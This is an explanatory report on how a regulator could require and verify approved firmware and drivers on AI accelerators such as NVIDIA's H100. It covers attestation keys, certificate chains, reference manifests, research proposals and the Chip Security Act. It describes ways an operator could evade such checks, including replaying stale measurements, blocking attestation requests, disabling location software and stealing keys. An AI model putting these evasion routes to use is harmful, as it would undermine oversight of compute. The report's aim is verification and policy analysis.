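# Requiring Regulator-Approved Software on AI Accelerators, and Whether Compliance Can Be Verified

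## What does it mean to require approved software on an AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) like NVIDIA's H100 or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The chip depends on firmware, meaning low-level programs that run on its own control processors, and on a driver in the server's operating system. There may also be monitoring software, which records or reports how or where someone uses the chip. To control these programs, a regulator could publish a list of permitted versions (the approved stack) and forbid anyone to run an accelerator with anything else.

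Such a rule is harder to check than to write, because software leaves no visible mark on a chip and an operator can replace it once an inspector has left. The usual solution is remote attestation, in which the device computes cryptographic fingerprints of the programs it loads, signs the list and sends it to a remote party, who compares it with published values. Large cloud companies already check their own servers this way. A regulator owns neither the servers nor the software, so how far it can trust the result depends largely on how an accelerator starts up and who supplies each component.

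### From power-on to a running job

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the security of the H100 on a typical server, which had two AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs and ran Linux. When the power comes on, the host computer and the GPUs start separately. On the host, boot code on the main board (the BIOS, or its successor UEFI) sets up the hardware and starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel.

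Each GPU has a small security processor that starts without waiting for the host. It runs code from read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture and, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, has finished starting by the time the driver loads. The GPU board also carries the VBIOS, a set of firmware images in flash memory. Firmware on the GPU reads these images to start several of the chip's microcontrollers, also before the driver loads, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS*. Flash memory can be rewritten, and Gu and colleagues count an attacker who rewrites the VBIOS among the threats the H100's protections must withstand.

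The operating system then loads NVIDIA's kernel driver, which brings more firmware with it. This firmware runs on the GPU System Processor, which handles the chip's initialisation and management. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it ships with the driver and is stored on the host's disk rather than on the GPU, in a folder named after the driver version. The driver passes it to the GPU at start-up, and the security processor checks a signature before any of it runs. The driver used to do much of this firmware's work on the host's processor. NVIDIA's note on the change, quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes a single driver with one portion on the host and one on the GPU. A regulator could therefore not approve the driver and the firmware as unrelated items, and the files on the operator's disk determine what a GPU will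 run after its next restart.

An approved software stack would have to specify the permitted settings as well as the versions. NVIDIA's manual, which covers several generations of GPU, documents a driver parameter that turns this firmware off. GPUs of the H100's generation also store options that take effect at the next restart, including a confidential-computing mode that shields the GPU's data from the host.

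Programs use the GPU through NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which sit above the kernel driver. The AI job runs above those libraries, often inside a virtual machine. A monitoring component can be part of the firmware or an ordinary program on the host. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a host program called a "trust agent" that collects measurements on a server and sends them to a central service. The agent can be added to the list of programs to measure, so that tampering with it shows up.

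Outsiders can inspect only some of these layers. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but the firmware beneath it and the CUDA software above it remain largely closed.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The H100's start-up procedure uses SHA-384, which produces a 384-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a changed file gives a different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second file to match a given hash. In this field, a measurement is the hash of a program or configuration file. It identifies the file exactly but doesn't show what the file does.

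A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer hashes the file and computes the signature from that hash with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. For example, a chip maker can sign a certificate stating that a certain key belongs to a certain chip. Someone must also vouch for the chip maker's key, so certificates form chains, each ending at a root key that the verifier has already decided to trust.

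A nonce is an unpredictable number that is used only once. The party checking the device sends it a nonce, and the device includes that nonce in the message it signs. A replayed old message fails the check because it contains the wrong number.

### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot stops unauthorised code before it runs, while measured boot lets code run and records what it was so that someone else can judge it. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification for the Open Compute Project (an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs), makes this distinction and describes how secure boot works. Fuses on the chip hold a hash of the firmware signer's public key, burned in before the device enters service. At each start, the read-only code copies the firmware and its accompanying public key into internal memory, hashes the key and compares the result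 with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and the firmware runs only if the signature is valid. That firmware can then check the next stage.

Secure boot is useful to a regulator but too coarse, because it accepts every version that the key holder has signed and not revoked, and an approved list would normally be shorter. It also gives outsiders no evidence of which version the chip accepted. Kelly's specification allows a device to require two signatures, the manufacturer's and the customer's, with neither able to override the other. If a regulator held the second key, the chip itself would enforce the list. But the specification also requires that control of a device can pass completely to a new owner, whose keys may replace the manufacturer's. This is good practice when a buyer distrusts the supplier, but it complicates enforcement against a buyer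 the regulator distrusts.

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the hash where later code cannot alter it. For the host's software that place is commonly a trusted platform module (TPM), a dedicated security chip. Software cannot write freely to the TPM's measurement registers. It can only read a register or extend it, by the rule

new value = hash(old value joined to the next measurement)

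so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, which describes the company's Azure cloud, gives this restriction as a reason why a boot log is hard to forge. A malicious program that loads late cannot erase its own entry, because an earlier stage made the entry before the program ran. All of this depends on the first link, the root of trust, which no earlier stage measures. Bartock and colleagues advise keeping it as small as possible. They also point out a drawback of putting it in unchangeable hardware, which is that nobody can patch it.

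Remote attestation sends the record to another party. The verifier sends a nonce, and the device signs the nonce and its measurements with a key that only it holds. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a working system in which the scheduler challenges a machine to report just before giving it work. A machine whose measurements don't match its signed policy receives no jobs or user data. Google found that most failures come from bugs in software rollouts. A regulator should probably expect the same, and ask about a mismatch before treating it as evasion.

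Google can enforce attestation results because it assigns the jobs. Attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard. A regulator doesn't assign jobs, so it would need another way to enforce the results, such as a fine or a licence it can withdraw.

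### The parties to an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for the parties involved. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a set of roles, and one organisation may hold several of them. The document is informational and does not prescribe a particular protocol. Under an approved-software rule, its main roles would be assigned as follows.

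| Role | Task | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The accelerator and its host, in the operator's data centre |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's identity and its ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that known software should produce | Today usually the chip maker |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The chip maker, an independent service or the regulator |
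| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

NVIDIA already fills three of these roles for its own GPUs. It generates the reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and an IETF working-group wiki lists its public service as a source of both reference values and endorsements. It also runs a verifier. Intel documents an arrangement for servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in which NVIDIA's verifier evaluates the GPU and Intel's own service acts independently as a second verifier. A regulator interested in the whole approved stack would need evidence about the host as well as the accelerator.

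A regulator could apply its list of approved software at the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues have a "verifier owner" set the appraisal rules, and one rule they mention is that a value must belong to a set of reference values. The regulator could take the reference values NVIDIA publishes and accept only those for versions it has approved. It would not have to compute any hashes itself, but it would rely on NVIDIA to state correctly which hash belongs to which version.

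A regulator's rule changes the operator's position most. In Google's system, the operator is both verifier and relying party, and wants to know the truth about its own machines. Under the rule, the operator possesses the attester, whose evidence may count against the operator.

A machine's evidence can be checked and reported to the regulator in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party, here the regulator. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Operators might prefer the passport model because it exposes less about their machines, but the regulator may then receive only a yes or no, with no measurements to check again later.

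### Four claims in "this accelerator runs approved software"

Suppose that a report arrives, the signature is valid and every hash matches. The statement that the accelerator runs approved software can still contain four different claims:

- The device is genuine.
- It loaded the listed software.
- That software is still running, unchanged.
- The software does what the regulator thinks it does.

Comparing hashes provides direct evidence only for the claim about loading. That evidence is strong because, if the root of trust is sound, a match means that the device measured exactly the expected file. The comparison covers only the files and settings that the device measures, so it cannot verify a component missing from the device's report.

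Whether a device is genuine depends on its key and certificates. The IETF's *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* therefore lists device identity and software inventory as separate goals. NVIDIA combines the two, describing attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Authentic firmware is not necessarily approved, since NVIDIA may have signed many versions that a regulator has not accepted. A genuine device may also be unknown to the regulator. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A regulator would likewise need a register of accelerators, if only to notice which ones had sent no report.

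A signed report may not show that the software is still running unchanged, because a nonce proves only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measurements under the signature may be much older, since a device can take them at boot and store them. A server that started in January can send a freshly signed report in June about what it loaded in January. By then, an attacker may have exploited a flaw in the running program and altered its behaviour in memory without changing the file on disk. Bartock and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate subject with separate defences, and they attribute about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities that security updates fix each year to errors in handling memory. In Azure, Microsoft supplements boot-time checks with a policy, enforced after boot, on which drivers and other privileged programs may run.

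A measurement cannot show what software does, because a version with a hidden function or an undiscovered flaw matches its reference value as well as a sound one. Someone has to examine the code and confirm that the file on the accelerator came from it. Google concedes that software attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. The Trusted Computing Group says a hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. The group also recommends publishing the deployed files and recording them in a public log, which would make it hard to introduce a malicious version and hide it, though there is no guarantee that anyone will check. Accelerator firmware is also closed, so a regulator would have to obtain the source code from the manufacturer or accept the manufacturer's description of it.

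## Who proposes such a requirement, and what does the law ask for now?

No country appears to require AI accelerators to run approved software. Researchers have worked out parts of such a requirement since 2023, usually as a way to enforce limits on AI training or chip exports. The US Congress is considering a narrower requirement that exported AI chips come with some way to show that nobody has smuggled them.

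### Research proposals from 2023 to 2025

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how a government could check that nobody was training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Accelerators would have to run firmware that occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural-network weights in their memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later. Developers would also keep records of each training run, detailed enough to prove which run produced the saved weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would suggest that the developer had carried out a run without declaring it. Shavit also proposed monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked accelerators.

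When a check fails in Shavit's scheme, the consequences come from the government, or from other states if the rules belong to a treaty, and the chip itself does nothing. Under a treaty, the states would have to agree on the logging firmware, and each would want proof that the others' accelerators were running it. The scheme therefore needs something like an approved stack before its other parts can work.

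*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes building enforcement into the chip. A security module on each accelerator would check that the firmware is valid and up to date and that the chip has a current operating licence. If either check fails, the module can block the chip or limit what it does. The manufacturer would sign the firmware, and a regulator could decide who receives licences, directly or through the manufacturer. This is the research proposal closest to an approved-software rule, because the chip's operation depends on whether its firmware passes the check. The report argues that commercial devices already contain much of the necessary technology, though it would need hardening against owners who attack their own chips.

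In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, suggested that the government might exempt chips with suitable built-in limits from export controls that would otherwise apply. One of RAND's mechanisms is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence that permits a limited amount of use. The chip checks the licence without a network connection and stops when the allowance runs out, until its owner obtains another. Such a licence doesn't by itself restrict which driver or monitoring program the operator installs. But the firmware that checks the licence would have to be mandatory, since an owner who could replace it could skip the check.

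In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara and colleagues considered a wider set of facts that chips could report verifiably, such as how much computing power a training run used and how its cluster was configured. The paper grew out of a workshop and mostly sets out open research questions. Its ideas would need considerable work before a regulator could adopt them as a rule.

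### Three ways to make approval a condition of operation

The simplest way to enforce such a requirement is a legal duty that the regulator checks by audit. The operator must run only approved versions and send attestation reports at intervals or on demand. If a report shows an unapproved version, the accelerator keeps running while the regulator asks why, and the regulator may then fine the operator or revoke a permit. This is sensible if most mismatches are accidental, as Google found on its own machines. But the regulator receives evidence only if the operator sends it, so the law would have to treat a missing report as a failure, and the regulator would need inspectors to follow it up.

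A second way is to withhold something the operator needs, such as the key to an encrypted model, a driver update or a connection to a cloud service, until it passes attestation. Google's scheduler does this by giving no work to a machine that fails. The sanction is automatic, and the chip needs no new ability to disable itself.

Withholding something until an operator passes a check is only effective if the operator needs what is withheld. A company that trains its own models on its own servers already has the weights, the data and a working driver, so a regulator may have little to withhold. Keys that expire quickly would force repeated checks, but legitimate work would then stop whenever the verifier was down.

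Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences for advanced GPUs to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. A chip could connect only after its licence had been verified. The article doesn't mention approved software as a condition of the licence, though adding that condition would bring the bill close to an approved-stack rule.

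The third way is a licence that the chip enforces, as in the CNAS and RAND designs. The regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, signs a licence for a particular chip and a limited period or amount of use. The licence could also list the measurements of the approved software. At start-up, the chip's firmware checks the signature and compares the software it is about to load with the list. Without a valid licence, the chip runs slowly or not at all. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless even if nobody found it.

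This is the strictest of the three versions and the most dangerous to get wrong. Whoever holds the signing key can stop every accelerator in the fleet, on purpose or by mistake, and anyone who steals a copy of the key can license anything. Accelerators already in use would need new firmware, and possibly new hardware, to enforce a licence. Chip makers have this version in mind when they object to a "kill switch".

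### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has considered regulating the location of chips rather than their software. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its purpose is to detect and prevent chip smuggling to unauthorised countries and users, according to *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

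Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, quotes the main passages of the March text and compares them with the original bill. The text defines a "chip security mechanism" as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and then gives examples. A later version sets out the examples in full. It is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered for the annual defence bill in a text dated 28 June. The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

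- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has approval to use the chips
- periodic statements, by a US-headquartered company or another organisation that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges timed signals with the chip
- any other method that, in the Secretary's judgement, can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

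The amendment calls the company's statements about its own stock "attestations". They are unrelated to the signed measurements used in remote attestation.

As Rehman points out, any one of the mechanisms can be enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. If it accepted audits, an exporter could comply without any special software on the chip. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an operator might have time to move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived. A rule requiring approved software would have the same weakness if it relied on announced visits, because an operator can reinstall approved software faster than it can move a rack of servers.

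The deadlines are longer than in the first version, and some duties are weaker. All periods in the table run from the date the law takes effect.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year; must include the duty to report | Within one year; may include the duty to report |
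| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If the Secretary finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | Must require them | May require them | May require them |

The Secretary would have up to two years after the assessment to require the stronger mechanisms. Rehman calculates that, in the worst case, they would arrive about four years after the law passed.

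The duty to report tampering is the part of the Act most relevant to software. Under the March text, companies must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. They get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. They must also report evidence that someone tried to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" it. An operator could therefore trigger a report by replacing the firmware that answers location checks, but not by running an unapproved driver that leaves the location check alone.

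Huizenga's amendment makes this reporting duty optional and adds more steps before any rule takes effect. The Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms to propose, and publish draft regulations within 270 days. The report may also recommend looser export controls for products that include the mechanisms, which resembles the bargain in RAND's proposal. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and certain other conditions held, but would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

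The amendment would also let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of each exported product. Rehman argues that keeping this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty. The same record could serve as the register of accelerators that an approved-software rule would need.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appeared five days later.

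Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, a Reuters article, that the bill of more than 4,000 pages includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. These requirements were not yet law on 8 December. The House could have voted on the bill that week, but both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The March and June texts differ on whether companies must report tampering, so the strength of that duty depends on the wording finally enacted.

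Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite, said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Such a licence would be a legal permission to use chips over a network, not a licence that the chip checks.

### Does any of this require an approved stack?

The committee text and Huizenga's amendment both require proof that a chip has not been illegally diverted. Neither sets up a list of permitted firmware or driver versions. The December bill, as Reuters describes it, also concerns tracking. A company could in principle comply with such a law while running any software it liked for its AI work.

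The signal-timing option does depend on some software, because of how it works. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

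greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a landmark's signal within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways. Slow networks and processing can only add to the delay, so that limit still holds, but a slow reply proves little. The method also fails if someone takes the chip's secret key and puts it in another computer near the landmark. A regulator that relied on these checks would therefore want to know that genuine software was guarding the key and answering the signal, so it would in effect need a list of approved software with that one item on it.

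In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, defends an earlier version of the bill. It says that location checks would extend the remote attestation that NVIDIA's GPUs already offer, and that the chip's owner would control the software. Owner control makes the proposal easier for customers to accept, but the owner is also the party under suspicion. The owner could stop the chip from replying to location checks by switching off the software, and the regulator would then have to decide whether the missing replies meant smuggling, a network fault or a chip in storage.

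A wider software requirement could come in the Act's second stage. Under Huizenga's amendment, the later assessments must examine ways to prevent tampering with the chips and their unauthorised use, including each method's cost and how easily someone could defeat it. The Secretary may then require stronger mechanisms on exports. This power might cover a rule that exported accelerators must prove they run unmodified firmware, but the amendment leaves that decision to the Secretary.

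The amendment also states that it does not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. CAIS Action Fund, citing similar words in the earlier version, says that the Act forbids kill switches. The clause looks weaker than a ban, because the Secretary may still be free to require such mechanisms under another power, and the amendment expressly preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Still, the amendment does not mandate licences that the chip enforces.

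The Act would also cover only some of the hardware that an approved-stack rule is meant to cover. It would apply to exported products designed or marketed for data centres, but not to accelerators inside the United States, where many of the largest AI companies train their models. It would also exclude ordinary central processors on their own, although much of the software that controls an accelerator runs on one.

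### The EU, the UK and China

The European Union and the United Kingdom do not appear to have a comparable rule. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers and users of AI systems and models. It identifies the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, but doesn't prescribe the firmware of the accelerators they are trained on. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer in subject. Its main duties fall on manufacturers of digital products, who will have to protect the integrity of their software and supply security updates. It doesn't establish a regulator-approved list of software versions that data centres may run. The UK's security rules for consumer devices do not cover data-centre accelerators.

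China has opposed features of this kind in American chips. In 2025, its cyber regulator questioned NVIDIA over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

### The dispute over chip tracking

The Act's supporters start with the scale of smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* quotes an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. Both figures are uncertain because smuggled goods are hard to count,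 but few people now deny that the problem exists. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled.

CAIS Action Fund argues that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, that a software update could add this feature, and that the software would have no access to the customer's models or data. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also expects tracking to help exports, arguing that without it the government can only prevent smuggling by blocking sales to whole regions.

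Timing alone could place a chip within 50 miles of a single landmark only if the reply returned in about half a millisecond, which would require a nearby landmark and a very direct connection. PC Gamer thought it unlikely that timing could narrow a GPU's position beyond the country it was in. Knowing the country might be enough to catch a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China, but a regulator would need other information to send inspectors to the right building.

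The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted by Newsroom America. CAIS Action Fund describes related objections from technology trade groups, which wanted the technology validated at the scale of a global deployment before any mandate and pointed out that many data centres have no outside network connection. CAIS Action Fund answers that the first demand is circular, since nobody can validate a global deployment without deploying, and that isolated sites could use audits or company statements. Those methods are reasonable for checking location, but they would help less with approved software, because an inventory can show that a chip is in the building without showing what it runs.

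NVIDIA has publicly refused to build in hidden controls. In a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that secret backdoors are only vulnerabilities that need to be removed. This objection is strong against a licence that the chip enforces, since attackers could look for ways to misuse the shutdown function, but much weaker against signed reports that customers know about. NVIDIA itself offers customers a GPU fleet monitoring program, which a spokesperson described to Tom's Hardware as a "customer-installed software agent".

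NVIDIA seems to have been more positive about feasibility in private than its trade association was in public. Foster said that NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America. Foster co-sponsored the Act, so he has an interest in the claim, but CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and reports working prototypes on H100s. "Infeasible" therefore looks too strong, but "untested" is still fair for a system covering hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want to defeat it.

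The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found timed signals and physical inspections the most feasible. Signals cost less than inspections and scale better, and inspectors can then investigate suspicious cases. They expect such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also warn of significant shortcomings that they think the debate has neglected.

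CSET advises BIS to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, and to decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one. It says a single entity should be responsible for reporting a chip outside its intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

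NVIDIA would face the same conflict under an approved-software rule if it verified reports about chips it had sold. A certified third party could verify the reports instead with little change to the accelerator, though NVIDIA would still supply the reference values.

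## How does an accelerator prove which firmware it is running?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are the best-documented example of firmware attestation. NVIDIA developed the procedure for its confidential-computing mode, but a regulator would also need it to work on GPUs with that mode switched off. NVIDIA's current attestation toolkit supports both cases.

### An attestation key that depends on the firmware

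During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key, the device identity key, into fuses on each H100. In a 2023 white paper, NVIDIA wrote that it keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. Outsiders cannot verify this, and anyone with a copy of the private key could imitate the GPU. Gu and colleagues, who pieced together the design from patents, driver code and experiments, concluded that only one security processor on the GPU can read the key.

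The GPU then starts in stages. Gu and colleagues report the order, which an NVIDIA engineer described on the company's forum. On some boards, a separate security chip starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU's own security processor. That processor's unchangeable boot code checks the same firmware independently. The driver supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware in two pieces. The smaller one, called the first mutable code, is the first replaceable program to run there. It verifies and starts the larger one, which manages the GPU.

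The GPU does not sign its reports with the identity key. It mixes the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key pair, the attestation key. In outline:

attestation key = KDF(fused secret, H(firmware))

H is a hash function, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a key and is impractical to reverse. The same inputs always give the same key, so a GPU with unchanged firmware derives the same attestation key after every full reset. Changed firmware has a different hash, so the GPU derives a different key. The changed firmware cannot compute the old key without the fused secret, which the hardware is designed to prevent it from reading.

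The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Such a certificate can also contain a hash of the firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one certificate on the BlueField-3 network processor contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the next contains a hash of the runtime firmware. For GPUs, NVIDIA's verifier compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the one in the report.

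Deriving the attestation key from the firmware makes it possible to recover after the key is stolen. Suppose a flaw in version 1 of the firmware lets an attacker copy the key. Once the owner installs version 2, the GPU derives a new key that the attacker does not have, and verifiers can reject the old one because its certificate belongs to version 1. Google recommends this design partly because it allows this recovery, and its attestation system follows a published standard for it, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). The design would not help if the attacker had copied the fused secret.

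Some firmware changes may leave the key unchanged. Gu and colleagues write only that "specific firmware measurements" go into it, so a change to another component might show up only in the report. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and that the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. A new key or hash would therefore usually mean a different NVIDIA release, unless someone had bypassed the signature check.

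### The request and the signed report

The verifier and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one part of a computer request certificates and signed measurements from another. The attestation report is the GPU's response to an SPDM request for measurements, according to NVIDIA's verifier documentation.

An attestation begins with a nonce. NVIDIA's white paper calls for at least 128 random bits, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a guide for customers who rent GPUs, uses 256. A program on the host passes the nonce to the kernel driver, which sends it to the GPU with the attestation request. The GPU puts the nonce in its report, signs the report with the attestation key and returns it through the driver. The operator controls the driver and can therefore block the request, but cannot alter the report without invalidating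 the signature.

Google Cloud's guide also shows how to save the report to a file and verify it later. A regulator could use this option to run the check itself instead of leaving it to the operator. The regulator would choose the nonce, get the file from the operator, and verify it on its own computer.

The report has 64 records, each containing a code for the record's format, a size and a hash. According to NVIDIA, the hashes cover the GPU's fixed hardware configuration, its VBIOS, the state of the hardware after start-up, some settings that can change while it runs, and microcode that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA measures only a selection that matters for security. Hashing all the GPU's memory and registers would be impractical, partly because NVIDIA would have to work out an expected value for everything. The measurements leave out the kernel driver on the host, although NVIDIA calls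 some of the records "driver" measurements.

A separate block in the report gives the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier needs them to find the right reference values.

### Five certificates

The verifier uses five certificates to link the key that signed the report to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues extracted these certificates from an H100 and its driver.

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
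|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's attestation key | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's identity key | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's key for certifying individual GPUs | NVIDIA's model key | The driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's key for that model of GPU | NVIDIA's root key | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | The root key itself | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

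The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because the received one came from a driver on the operator's machine. A malicious driver could supply a false root and a consistent set of false certificates beneath it, and every signature in that chain would be valid. By checking against its own copy, the verifier detects that the chain does not lead to NVIDIA.

The verifier also queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leak. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". It signs each response and includes a nonce, so nobody can replay a "good" response from before a revocation.

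A data centre with no outside connection cannot make this query. NVIDIA's white paper says such sites can verify reports locally but warns that their revocation data may be out of date. A regulator could still query the service if it took saved reports away and checked them at its own office.

### Finding the reference values

The verifier has now established that a genuine GPU signed the report, but it cannot yet judge the hashes. For that it needs two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), which are signed files listing the measurements that a particular version should produce. NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS images separately, so each has its own manifest. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives these two identifiers as examples:

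- `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`
- `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001`

GH100 is the chip inside the H100, and 535.104.05 is the driver version. The VBIOS identifier ends with the VBIOS version, 96.00.5E.00.01, written without dots. The numbers before it appear to identify the board and chip variant.

NVIDIA's manifest service also lists all the identifiers it holds. An IETF wiki page from April 2025 shows that the list includes firmware for NVIDIA's network cards and switches, which a regulator might also want to cover. According to NVIDIA's guide, users download manifests with a key from a developer account.

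A GPU manifest is an XML file. The guide's example is for driver version 590.16 on the newer GB100 chip. The file lists the product and version, followed by numbered entries. Each entry has a 384-bit hash, a flag indicating whether the entry is in use, and the number of alternative values it allows. NVIDIA's signature and certificates are at the end.

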